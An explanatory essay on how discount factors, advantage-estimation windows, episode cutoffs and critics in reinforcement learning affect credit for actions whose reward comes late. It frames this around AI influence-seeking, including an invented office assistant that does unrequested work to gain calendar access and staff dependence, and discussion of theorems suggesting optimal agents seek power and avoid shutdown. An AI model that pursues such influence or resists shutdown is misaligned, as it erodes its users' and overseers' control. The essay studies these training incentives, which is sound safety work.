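# How Discounting, Short Horizons and Variance Reduction Affect the Reinforcement of Slow-Payoff Behavior

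## How a late reward reaches an early action

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the *agent*, by trial and error. The agent takes *actions* in an *environment* and may receive a number, the *reward*, after each one. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule by which it picks actions, to increase the average total reward. Researchers used the method on video games and simulated walking robots before developers applied it to language models. For a language model, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the situation it acts in is the prompt plus everything written so far (Wang, Ramnath et al., 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

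When a reward comes late, it is hard to work out which action earned it. A chess program that wins on move 60 may have won because of move 12, but the final score doesn't identify that move. Marvin Minsky described this difficulty in 1961, and researchers still call it the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) stresses that feedback in most real decision problems is noisy and late and carries little information about its causes, which makes it hard to tell luck from skill.

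Practitioners commonly keep such training stable by discounting late rewards, limiting how much of the future an update includes, subtracting reference values, and clipping large rewards. Some of these methods also reduce the credit an early action receives for a late reward. This matters because one kind of behavior that worries safety researchers, an AI system gaining access or reliance that it can use later, tends to be rewarded late.

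### One update, step by step

The methods at issue are mostly *policy-gradient* methods. The policy is a neural network whose parameters, written θ, turn the current situation (the *state*, s) into a probability for each available action, π_θ(a|s). One round of training goes like this:

1. The agent makes an attempt, sampling actions from its current probabilities, while the training system records every state, action and reward.
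2. For each action, the system adds up the rewards from that moment on. The sum is the *return*, G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + … The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. At γ = 1 all rewards count alike.
3. The system subtracts the return it expected from that state. The difference is an estimate of the action's *advantage*.
4. The system shifts θ so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely in that state and actions with a negative advantage become less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

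The update follows an estimate of E[Σ_t Â_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t)]. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the chosen action more probable. The sign of the estimated advantage Â_t determines whether the update moves in that direction or the opposite one, and its size determines how far. The method has no model of causes, so an action gets credit for whatever came after it, including outcomes it did not cause. The method relies on that undeserved credit averaging out over many attempts.

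The basic algorithm, REINFORCE (1992), omits step 3 and works on average, but slowly. If users rate an assistant from 1 to 5, for example, every return is positive, so each update pushes up the probability of the sampled action, and a good action gains on the others only because its push is bigger. Subtracting a *baseline*, a reference value that depends on the state but not on the action, removes much of the noise in the updates without changing their average. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all the actions must sum to one, so applying the same push to all of them has no effect in expectation.

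The usual baseline is the state's *value*, V(s), which is the average return the current policy earns from that state. Q(s,a) is the average return when the agent takes action a first and then follows its policy. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better the action is than the policy's default behavior. With this baseline, the update favors an action exactly when its advantage is positive, and the noise is close to the lowest achievable, as Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*.

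Nobody knows V in advance, so many systems train a second network, the *critic*, to predict it. Other systems use algorithms that don't need a critic, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which was used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the rest of the group.

The system can also use a critic to avoid waiting for every later reward. It takes the rewards of the next few steps and uses the critic's prediction for the rest, a shortcut known as *bootstrapping*. According to Pignatelli and colleagues, the resulting estimate varies less from attempt to attempt but includes the critic's errors. In long tasks, limits on memory and computing often leave no alternative. With bootstrapping, an early action whose payoff comes after those few steps gets credit for it only if the critic has already learned that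 the action leads somewhere better.

The sum in step 2 can run only to the end of the *episode*, the stretch of experience whose rewards can affect the update to the actions within it. People often use the word more loosely. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, separates the "intuitive episode", a natural unit such as one game of chess or one chat with a user, from the "incentivized episode", the span whose consequences training pressures the model to optimize. The two often coincide, but confirming this requires checking the details of the training process. The incentivized episode can't be longer than training itself, so if training runs from January 1 to July 1, no update can respond to a consequence more than six months after the action. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode by shared reward, so work from several transcripts can form one episode if a single score covers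 all of it, while a model's later confession of its own mistakes forms a separate episode if it earns a separate reward.

Language models usually receive one score at the end of an episode. With γ = 1, the setting in the formulas of Wang and colleagues, the return at every token equals that score, so a late reward within the episode reaches the first token at full strength, leaving aside the effect of any critic. The problem is with payoffs that arrive in a later conversation, outside the episode.

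### Behavior that pays late

*Slow-payoff behavior* is an action that lowers reward or adds none now, and raises it only after a long delay. An example is a programming agent tidying a codebase before adding to it. *Influence-seeking*, which means acting to gain access, resources, reliance or standing that can be used later, is usually slow-payoff behavior too.

The reward for gaining influence comes late more or less by definition, because influence is valuable for what it makes possible afterward. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and its formula subtracts the reward of the agent's current state, so that only future rewards count. If each state's reward is a random draw between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, while a state from which the agent can settle in the better of two places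 has a power of 2/3. The whole difference comes from rewards at later steps. At γ = 0, an optimal policy maximizes only the next reward, so it doesn't favor a route with more options unless that route's next reward is higher. The paper's theorems concern optimal policies rather than trained ones, and Thorstad criticizes what people infer from them in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. These objections don't affect the point about timing, which depends only on the definition of power.

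Some influence-seeking is rewarded immediately, though. Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, expects influence-seeking systems to gain ground at first mostly by being useful, for instance by giving reasonable advice so that people consult them more widely. Good advice gets a good rating right away, so training would reinforce it even with the shortest possible horizon. Only influence-seeking that sacrifices immediate reward depends on credit from later rewards, so this is the kind that methods for shortening horizons affect.

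In an invented example, a company sells an assistant to offices and trains it on user ratings. With each new customer, the assistant spends some of the first week on work nobody requested. It learns how the files are arranged, offers to take over the calendar, and builds report templates that only it maintains. Sessions run a little slower and the ratings dip. Six weeks later, the staff route most of their work through the assistant, and the work goes faster because it already has the access and background knowledge it needs. Ratings are then higher than they would have been without the early work.

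One observer might call this good onboarding and another might call it cultivating dependence, but the update is the same either way. Training strengthens the first-week actions if the later ratings count toward them and weakens them otherwise. The assistant's motive doesn't affect the update either. Redwood Research reserves "influence-seeker" for a system that wants influence over the AI's behavior for its own sake, which is narrower than the sense used here. An assistant without that desire can still learn the habit if training rewards it.

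An early action earns credit only if it leads to reward under the agent's current policy. Pignatelli and colleagues give the example of picking up a key, which is pointless if the agent never opens the door. Likewise, access to a calendar doesn't help an assistant that schedules badly. The agent may have to learn the later skill before the early action earns any credit.

### The running example

Suppose an action lowers the reward by 0.1 now, raises it by 1.0 after 100 steps, and changes nothing else. Its true net value is −0.1 + 1.0 = +0.9.

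Using the word "true" here assumes that the developer cares about the plain sum of rewards, in which a reward at step 100 is worth as much as a reward now. Schulman and colleagues make the same assumption, treating γ as a setting for controlling noise rather than as part of the goal. For a developer who values later rewards less, the number would be smaller and discounting would not be a mistake.

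Schulman and colleagues also supply a convenient way to picture the action, which they call the response function. For each delay l, it is the expected reward l steps later given the action, minus the expected reward l steps later from that state in general. For an action the agent rarely takes, the response function here is −0.1 at l = 0, +1.0 at l = 100, and zero everywhere else. At γ = 1 the advantage is the sum of these entries. (If the agent already takes the action with probability p, the state's average includes it, and the advantage falls to 0.9 × (1 − p).)

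Learning can be slow even when credit is assigned perfectly. In a two-way choice between taking the action and skipping it, the expected gradient with respect to the action's log-odds is p(1 − p) × 0.9, where p is the probability of taking the action. This is 0.225 when the agent takes the action half the time and about 0.009 when it takes it once in a hundred attempts. A rare action is reinforced slowly whether its payoff is early or late, so slow learning alone is not evidence that discounting, a short horizon or variance reduction is the cause.

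### Bias, variance and censoring

Reinforcement of the action can fail in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

With *bias*, the credit is wrong on average. Let w be the fraction of the late reward that reaches the update, so the expected credit is −0.1 + w. At w = 0.5 the credit is +0.4, and training still reinforces the action, though more weakly than it should. At w = 0.1 the credit is zero, and below that it is negative, so training discourages an action that is worth taking. According to Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, this problem often arises because standard methods use closeness in time as a stand-in for relevance, which fails when outcomes are delayed. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise because more data does not remove it, and an algorithm with unlimited samples can still settle on a poor policy.

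*Variance* leaves the average credit at +0.9 but makes it hard to detect. Suppose 100 steps of unrelated events each add random reward with a standard deviation of 1. The return then has a standard deviation of about 10, more than ten times the effect of the action. If the noise is bell-shaped and the baseline is perfect, an attempt that includes the action still falls below the baseline about 46 times in 100, so the direction of any single update is close to random. Over enough attempts, the errors average out and the +0.9 becomes detectable. Noise therefore delays the learning of a good action but does not, on average, train against it.

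In statistics, *censoring* means that observation stops before the event of interest. In the office case, suppose the company treats each conversation as its own episode. The good rating in week seven is then in a different record from the first-week action, and that action's own update includes only the −0.1. Mathematically, this is bias with w = 0, but it deserves a separate name because the remedies for ordinary bias don't fix it. Setting γ to 1 cannot restore a reward that is missing from the record, and neither can another million conversations cut off at the same place. Somebody has to build a system that links the later rating to the earlier action, or find a signal available now that predicts the rating.

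The categories interact. Bootstrapping and discounting both add bias, but practitioners accept them because they lower variance. A device that shrinks the credit for a late payoff may therefore leave the action no worse off, since without the device, noise might obscure that credit throughout the training a developer's budget allows. For each device, we need to establish how it changes the expected credit of the +0.9 action and the noise around that credit, and whether the reward at step 100 enters the calculation at all.

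Two questions remain. The first is whether discounting, short horizons and variance reduction systematically weaken the reinforcement of actions like this one, beyond the effect of noise and delay alone. The mathematics of the update largely answers this. The second is whether, if they do, developers will relax these techniques as they learn to train on what happens after real people use a model's output. That also depends on what companies record about their users, and on whether they value outcomes weeks away enough to accept noisier training.

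## Discount factors

A discount factor γ < 1 makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives D steps after an action enters the return with weight γ^D. This weight depends only on the delay, so a reward that the action caused is discounted as much as one that followed by coincidence after the same delay.

Discounting measures delay from the action rather than from the start of the episode because implementations take a shortcut. The exact gradient of a discounted objective multiplies the update for step t by a further γ^t, so actions late in an episode would barely change the policy. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) points out that practical implementations usually leave this factor out. An action at step 900 therefore gets a full-sized update, and only the rewards after it shrink with delay.

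Developers have several reasons to set γ below 1. In a task with no natural end, an undiscounted sum can grow without limit. Discounting also reduces the noise that distant rewards add to the update, and it can protect against overfitting when data is scarce. Some safety researchers would deliberately set γ to 0. A given γ reduces the weight of a late payoff by the same amount, whatever the reason for choosing it.

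### Effective horizon and break-even delay

If an agent received a reward of 1 at every step forever, its discounted return would be 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). Practitioners call this number the *effective horizon*. It is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 20 steps at γ = 0.95. The weight on a reward falls smoothly with delay, with no cutoff at the effective horizon. It is about 0.37 for a reward one effective horizon away and about 0.05 for a reward three horizons away.

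The action in the running example costs 0.1 now and brings 1.0 after 100 steps, so its expected credit is −0.1 + γ^100:

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight of the late reward | Expected credit | Break-even delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00003 | −0.100 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.006 | −0.094 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.366 | +0.266 | 229 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.905 | +0.805 | 2,301 |
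| 1 | unlimited | 1 | +0.900 | none |

If an action costs 0.1 immediately and earns a reward of 1 after 100 steps, its true value is 0.9. At γ = 0.99, training still reinforces the action, but at about 30% of that value. At γ = 0.95, the late reward counts for 0.006, which is less than the cost, so training makes the action less likely. More data doesn't correct this bias.

The last column comes from a short derivation. Suppose an action lowers reward by c now and raises it by b after D steps. Training reinforces the action when bγ^D > c. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln γ, which is negative, gives D < ln(c/b)/ln γ. The right-hand side is the break-even delay. When b is ten times c, as in the example, the break-even delay is about 229 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 45 steps at γ = 0.95.

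For γ near 1, the break-even delay is roughly the effective horizon multiplied by ln(b/c). The delay therefore grows slowly with the payoff, from 2.3 horizons when the payoff is ten times the cost to 4.6 when it is a hundred times the cost. At γ = 0.95, the reward at step 100 would have to be about 17 rather than 1 for the action to break even.

However, influence usually brings repeated benefits. Access to a calendar, for example, is useful every day after the assistant gets it. If an action brings a lasting gain of g per step, starting D steps later, its discounted benefit is gγ^D/(1−γ), which is g times the weight γ^D times the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). A gain of 0.01 per step is thus equivalent to a single reward at step D of 1.0 when γ = 0.99, but only 0.2 when γ = 0.95. Lowering γ reduces the benefit of lasting influence both by shrinking the weight at step D and by shortening the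 effective horizon over which later gains count.

These horizons are often much shorter than the tasks. According to Tang and colleagues, the most common setting for simulated robots is γ = 0.99, although researchers judge the robots on the undiscounted total reward over 1,000 steps. Raising γ to 0.999 would match the horizon to the task, but they report that this rarely works well. They suggest that the estimates become too noisy or the differences between actions too small to learn.

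*Hierarchical Average Reward Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Dharmavaram, Riemer and Bhatnagar, 2020) shows the failure in a small delivery task. An agent on a grid earns 100 for delivering a parcel from one pickup point and 50 for delivering one from another. It also earns 10 at a spot on the way to the first parcel, or 20 at a spot on the way to the second. An agent trained on average reward per step, with no discounting, earned more per delivery cycle than a discounted one. By the break-even formula, if the routes were equally long, an agent with γ = 0.9 would give up the extra 50 for the extra 10 whenever delivery came more than about 15 steps after the spot. The same happens for any γ below 1 if the delay is long enough.

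### What counts as a step

A discount factor sets a horizon in steps, which can be converted to hours or weeks only once a step is defined. In *GEM*, a collection of training environments for language-model agents, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) distinguish three choices for the action taken at each step: a single token, a whole response, or an entire interaction including all its tool calls. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 tokens (about a paragraph) if each action is a token, and 100 turns (which might be a long working session) if each action is a response. If the entire interaction is one action, no discounting occurs within it.

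In the office example, the payoff comes six weeks after the early work. If a step is a day, the delay is 42 steps and the payoff has a weight of 0.66 at γ = 0.99. Even at γ = 0.95 the weight is 0.116, so a benefit ten times the cost would still slightly outweigh it. If a step is a turn and the assistant takes 50 turns a day, the delay is 2,100 steps, and at γ = 0.99 the weight is less than one in a billion.

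A developer who divides each step into n smaller ones has to replace γ with its nth root to keep the same horizon. If a turn has 500 tokens, a discount of 0.95 per turn is equivalent to about 0.9999 per token. So γ = 0.99 per token discounts far more heavily than γ = 0.95 per turn, even though 0.99 is closer to 1.

Even within one system, a small number of steps can span a long time. If a customer returns after six weeks and the training system joins the two conversations into one episode, the second conversation begins one turn after the first ended. A per-turn discount therefore barely reduces the weight of the later rating. I expect this to matter for products that people use occasionally, where many weeks can pass in a few turns.

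### What the power-seeking theorems assume about γ

Turner and colleagues do not prove a general rule that agents with a higher γ seek more power, though the arithmetic gives reason to expect one. Their results depend on γ in a particular way.

Some results in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" hold for every γ from 0 to 1. They establish that states with more options have more power under most reward functions, and that keeping options open tends to be optimal. "Most" means that if the rewards of any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffles favor the branch with more options as favor the other branch. The proofs require the larger branch to contain a copy of the smaller one, so that relabeling states turns every path through the smaller branch into a path through the larger. The paper calls such strict symmetries hard to satisfy.

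"At least as numerous" also allows a tie, which happens at γ = 0 if rewards are independent draws from the same distribution. The stronger versions, which rule out the reverse tendency, require γ to be strictly between 0 and 1.

The results that apply to more ordinary environments assume γ = 1, meaning that the agent maximizes its average reward per step over unlimited time. The paper's conclusion that such agents tend to avoid shutdown rests on one of these results. Such an agent ignores any temporary loss, because a finite loss doesn't change an average over unlimited time. For γ slightly below 1, the paper shows that an action which strictly increases power at γ = 1 still does so, but leaves open whether the results about optimal behavior also hold. The claim that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources is a conjecture.

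The paper's measure of power also leaves out much of the effect of the horizon. In its example with random rewards, the dead end has power 1/2 and the state with a choice of two places has power 2/3, whatever γ is. But the formulas for total discounted reward give the state with the choice an average advantage of γ/(6(1−γ)), which is about 0.17 at γ = 0.5, 1.5 at γ = 0.9 and 16.5 at γ = 0.99. The definition of power multiplies by (1−γ)/γ, which cancels this growth. If an agent had to give up 1 unit of reward to reach the better state, doing so would be worthwhile on average at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.5. For another state in the same example, measured power falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ rises, because the agent can visit its preferred place only every other step.

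So the theorems don't give a value of γ below which power-seeking stops. The break-even calculation is more useful for finding one, but it requires estimates of the initial loss, the later gain and the delay.

### The length tax

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) reports the most detailed measurement of discounting in language-model agents. Ma, Zhu and colleagues trained agents on AppWorld, a simulated set of applications in which an agent makes a series of tool calls to complete a request, such as moving a wake-up alarm and disabling the other alarms. Automatic checks on the final state determine whether the agent succeeded.

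Their method reruns these checks after every turn and rewards the turn for any change in the fraction passed. A fully successful attempt also earns a reward of 1 at the end. Credit for a turn has two parts. The first compares the whole attempt with other attempts at the same task, and the second compares the rewards from that turn onward with the average over all turns. Only the second part uses γ, which the researchers normally set to 1.

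They prove that when γ is below 1, an extra turn reduces the discounted value of later rewards. Suppose the agent inserts a turn that changes nothing in the environment, such as looking up a list. Every later reward then arrives one turn later and is multiplied by another factor of γ. If those rewards had a discounted value of F as seen from some earlier turn, that turn's return falls by (1−γ)F. Each extra turn removes 5% of the value still to come at γ = 0.95 and nothing at γ = 1. The researchers call this a *length tax*, and it depends on the number of turns, not on whether the extra turn was useful.

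Discounting also penalizes actions that delay later rewards. The running example leaves this out because the action there changes only its own two rewards. Suppose an assistant expects future rewards with a discounted value of 10, and a turn of early preparation delays all of them by one step. At γ = 0.95, the delay reduces that value by 0.5, five times the direct penalty of 0.1. This loss occurs only if the extra work delays later rewards, and not if the ratings arrive on fixed dates.

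The experiments used Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters (4B, 9B and 35B), and three training runs per setting. Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 increased the task completion rate from 68.5% to 71.5% at 4B, from 68.2% to 78.2% at 9B and from 65.1% to 78.7% at 35B. The sizes of these gains are uncertain because the discounted runs varied a lot, with standard deviations of 5.7 points at 9B and 7.4 at 35B. The gain at 4B is close to the variation between runs. The same change to GiGPO, a competing method, made no real difference at 4B but added about 6 points at 9B and 17 at 35B.

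In the training records, when every attempt in a group succeeded at its task, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit 92% to 94% of the time at γ = 0.95. When the researchers recalculated credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, this was true only 5% to 16% of the time. Attempts by models trained with the discount were 9% shorter at 4B and 20% shorter at 9B than those by models trained with ordinary GRPO, whereas training with γ = 1 gave lengths close to GRPO's.

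Accuracy fell along with length, mostly on tasks that were not easy:

| Model | Task difficulty | Average turns, γ = 1 | Average turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4B | Medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4B | Hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9B | Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9B | Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
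| 9B | Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Success on easy tasks barely changed for the 4B model but fell by more than 6 points for the 9B model, although Ma and colleagues describe it as almost unchanged. Success fell by the most points on medium tasks, while the 9B model's success rate on hard tasks fell by about half.

The preference for short successes accounts for only part of the loss. Another variant applied the discount only to groups in which every attempt succeeded. Performance did not drop at 4B, but it dropped by 4 to 5 points at the larger sizes, which is less than half of the full loss at 9B and about a third at 35B. The part of the credit that compares whole attempts also stays undiscounted, so with γ = 0.95 the two parts of the credit train the model toward different objectives. A system that discounted both consistently might do better or worse.

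This is still the closest thing to a direct test of how discounting affects slow-payoff behavior. Looking something up in AppWorld is rewarded only if it helps the agent pass a later check. The delays are short because an attempt can last at most 50 turns, but a discount factor of 0.95 still removed steps that the harder tasks needed.

### Tasks where fewer steps are better

Discounting helps when extra steps are wasteful. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time and needs about log₂(50) ≈ 5.6 guesses. With smaller γ, the model used fewer turns and moved toward this optimum.

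With γ = 1 and a reward only for the right answer, an agent that guesses 1, 2, 3 and so on gets the same return as one that uses binary search, provided it finds the answer before the turn limit. With γ = 0.9, success on the sixth guess is worth 0.59 at the first turn and success on the 25th is worth 0.08, so the discount rewards the agent for searching efficiently.

In GEM, Liu and colleagues say that applying GRPO to a whole interaction effectively fixes γ at 1. They count this as a limitation because it removes the incentive to solve problems quickly. They also object that this approach gives every turn the same credit. They instead use a version of REINFORCE that accepts any γ. Ma and colleagues cite GEM as arguing that γ < 1 is incompatible with group-based training over several turns, which is correct about the mechanics but can give the false impression that GEM favors γ = 1.

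*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi et al., 2025) helps to reconcile the two experiments. It shows that, for tasks with a single reward for a correct answer, the discounted objective is approximately p × (1 − (1−γ)(L−1)) when γ is near 1, where p is the probability of success and L is the average length of a successful attempt. If γ is close enough to 1, the best available policy has the highest success rate, and length matters only between policies that tie on success rate. At lower γ, a policy with shorter successful attempts can score higher even if it succeeds less often.

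Suppose one policy succeeds 80% of the time in 30 turns and another succeeds 60% of the time in 20 turns. At γ = 0.99 their discounted values are 0.60 and 0.50, so training favors the more reliable policy. At γ = 0.95 the values are 0.18 and 0.23, so training favors the quicker one. The switch happens at about γ = 0.97. This threshold depends on the task and on which policies the model can learn, so no single value of γ is safe in every case. In number guessing, the shorter strategy is also the more reliable one, so a developer can discount heavily without making the model less reliable, but this isn't true of hard AppWorld tasks.

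Ayoub and colleagues tested a form of discounting on mathematics problems and shortened the models' reasoning substantially without reducing accuracy. They used GRPO and gave a correct answer less reward the more reasoning tokens it used. All the tokens in an answer get the same credit, so this method doesn't reduce the credit for early actions relative to late ones the way ordinary discounting does.

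The company Moonshot AI also used a turn-level discount to train *Kimi Researcher*, an agent that carries out long research tasks. It multiplied the reward for step i of a correct attempt by γ^(T−i), where T is the total number of steps. If two correct attempts end with the same reward, the opening steps of the shorter one therefore get more credit. Moonshot said the aim was to make exploration more efficient.

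Other developers have chosen a discount by trying several values, though the evidence for their choices is mixed. In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. Their method, GTPO, uses γ = 0.9 per turn with at most three turns, so the first turn gets at least 81% of the final reward. Average scores on two benchmarks were 45.4 at γ = 0.5, 45.1 at 0.7, 46.9 at 0.9 and 46.2 at 1.

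The advantage of γ = 0.9 over γ = 1 is small, and GTPO's results give little reason to think that discounting caused it. The γ = 1 scores are identical to those of a run in another comparison. That run had neither discounting nor GTPO's partial rewards for failed attempts, whereas the γ = 0.9 run had both. In the other comparison, adding discounting alone lowered the average score from 46.2 to 45.3, and adding the partial rewards as well raised it to 46.9.

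Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) used a much heavier discount in *Kevin*, where they trained a model to write fast programs for graphics processors. The model writes a program, sees how it performs, and revises it over several turns. Each version gets a score for correctness and speed, and the credit for a turn is its own score plus the discounted scores of later versions. They settled on γ = 0.4, which gives an effective horizon of fewer than two turns. With four turns in training, the last score counts toward the first turn's credit at a weight of 0.064.

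Crediting each turn with only its own score, which is equivalent to γ = 0, failed to reward weak early versions that led to fast programs later. Giving every turn the best score of the attempt ignored what each turn had contributed. Further tests compared γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8, each with either the sum or the maximum of the later scores. The model trained with the sum and γ = 0.4 improved most over eight turns, although it scored lower on the first turn.

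A horizon this short can work here because every version receives a score. Suppose the first program is broken and scores 0, but leads directly to a correct one that scores 1.3. At γ = 0.4, the first turn still receives 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52. A preparation step whose only benefit came three turns later would receive much less. Baronio and colleagues' result supports 0.4 over 0.8 for this task, but it doesn't show whether discounting was necessary, because they didn't include an undiscounted sum in the comparison.

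### The default in language-model training

These turn-level systems are exceptions. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. Liu and colleagues likewise observe that successful token-level training tends to combine a single outcome reward with γ = 1. The survey covers published work, so it is weaker evidence about the largest developers' private settings.

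The default of no discounting suits most of this training. A response has an end, so the undiscounted sum is finite, and the single reward at the end reaches every token in full. In a response of 5,000 tokens, a discount factor of 0.999 per token would leave the first token with less than 1% of the reward, and a factor of 0.99 would leave it almost nothing. The model would then learn little from the result about how to begin a long chain of reasoning, which is where it chooses its approach.

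*Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) considers starting training with a lower γ and gradually raising it to 1, but rejects this as impractical for language models. The useful reward comes at the end of the response, so starting with a lower γ would shrink the signal that training needs. Changing γ during training would also keep changing the scale of the rewards, which could make training less stable.

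The survey suggests that γ < 1 could be a simple way to discourage long responses, much as Ayoub and colleagues used it. Developers who use it this way will also weaken credit for useful early work, and how much depends on whether they discount individual steps or only the final score. When agents work for hundreds of turns, developers have more reason to save steps, but a short horizon could also do more harm.

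With the usual γ = 1, discounting does not suppress influence-seeking within an episode. If an agent gains access on its second turn and uses it to earn a reward on its 200th, that reward counts in full toward the early action.

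## Short advantage windows and the end of the episode

Even with γ set to 1, a late reward may not count fully toward an early action. Systems with a critic usually have a second setting, λ, which gradually replaces observed rewards with the critic's predictions as the delay grows. Every training system also stops counting rewards at a time limit or at the end of an episode. How much λ or the cutoff weakens slow-payoff behavior depends largely on how well the critic predicts later rewards.

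### From n-step returns to GAE

A critic lets the training system judge an action after a single step. The system adds the reward to the critic's prediction for the next state and subtracts the prediction for the state before:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

This quantity, the *temporal-difference error*, is positive when the step went better than the critic predicted. Waiting for n rewards gives the *n-step* estimate of the advantage:

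Â_t^(n) = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^{n−1}r_{t+n−1} + γ^n V(s_{t+n}) − V(s_t)

The same estimate equals δ_t + γδ_{t+1} + … + γ^{n−1}δ_{t+n−1}, because the critic's intermediate predictions cancel in the sum. A small n keeps noise low but relies heavily on the critic. If the n steps reach the end of the episode, the estimate no longer bootstraps and uses the critic only as a baseline.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues analyzed, avoids choosing a single n. It averages all the n-step estimates, giving the n-step one a weight of (1−λ)λ^{n−1}, where λ is a number from 0 to 1. The average simplifies to

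Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

A reward D steps after the action appears only in the estimates with n greater than D. The weights of those estimates add up to λ^D, and discounting contributes another γ^D, so the observed reward counts with weight (γλ)^D. Collecting the critic's terms shows what replaces it:

Â_t = −V(s_t) + Σ_l (γλ)^l [r_{t+l} + γ(1−λ)V(s_{t+l+1})]

At each step, a fraction 1−λ of the remaining weight shifts from later rewards to the critic's prediction of them. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the estimate relies mainly on observed rewards for about 1/(1−λ) = 20 steps, and mostly on the critic's predictions after that.

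Although λ and γ appear side by side in the formula, Schulman and colleagues point out that γ < 1 biases the estimate however accurate the critic is, while λ < 1 biases it only when the critic is inaccurate.

### The running example with two critics

Suppose an action gives a reward of −0.1 now and 1.0 after 100 steps, with γ = 1. If the critic already predicts the payoff, the action gets its full credit immediately, even at λ = 0. The predicted value rises by 1.0 as soon as the agent acts, so δ_t = −0.1 + 1.0 = +0.9. The later errors are zero, even when the reward arrives, because it matches the prediction.

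Now suppose the critic's predictions are the same with or without the action. The first error is −0.1, and the next nonzero error is +1.0, which comes a hundred steps later and has a weight of λ^100. At λ = 0.95 the credit is −0.1 + 0.006 = −0.094, the same as a discount factor of 0.95 would give. Training then discourages the action, even though γ is 1.

If the critic predicts a fraction q of the payoff, the credit is −0.1 + q + (1−q)λ^100:

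| λ | Critic predicts all of the payoff | Half of it | None of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.900 | +0.400 | −0.100 |
| 0.95 | +0.900 | +0.403 | −0.094 |
| 0.99 | +0.900 | +0.583 | +0.266 |
| 1 | +0.900 | +0.900 | +0.900 |

At λ = 0.95, a critic that predicts a tenth of the payoff is enough to make the credit positive.

The prediction also doesn't have to rise right away. If it rises by the full 1.0 only 20 steps after the action, perhaps because a visible sign of progress appears, the credit is −0.1 + 0.95^20 = +0.26. The credit stays positive as long as the rise comes within about 45 steps, even though the reward comes after 100. It therefore depends on how soon the critic's prediction changes, which can be long before the payoff. A short window suppresses slow-payoff behavior only when the critic fails to predict the payoff early enough.

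In practice, critics' estimates are usually imperfect. Schulman and colleagues found that relying on the critic after a single step (λ = 0) caused too much bias and poor performance on their simulated robots, and that values of λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best.

### A short window on long answers

Developers carried those values of λ over to language models, where they proved risky. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) tried to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high school students. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method with a critic. The model reasoned at length before answering, and a checker gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

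The team first followed custom by setting λ to 0.95, a common value in work on simulated robots and Atari games, and starting the critic as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and less accurate.

Yuan and colleagues trace the collapse to two faults in the critic. One was its starting point. A reward model learns to score complete answers, and it tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. Used as a critic, it therefore predicted higher and higher values as an answer grew, whether or not the reasoning was any good. Each token seemed to have improved matters, these errors added up, and the earliest tokens received the most undeserved credit. The model came to favor what it wrote early on and stopped sooner. (A bad critic can thus inflate the credit for early actions as well as shrink it.)

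The other fault was signal decay. The critic's training targets used the same λ, so the final reward reached a token n places before the end with a weight of 0.95^n, which is 0.006 at 100 tokens and practically zero at 1,000. For most of a long answer, the critic learned from its own later predictions rather than from the final reward.

The remedy, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), addresses each fault separately. Before training the policy, the team trained the critic on complete outcomes from a fixed policy. They then set λ to 1 for the critic's targets and left the policy's λ at 0.95. They report that AIME scores rose from 5.6% to 49.0%, but the 5.6% comes from runs limited to 8,000 tokens and the 49.0% from a run limited to 16,000. At 8,000 tokens, the full method scored 41.9%.

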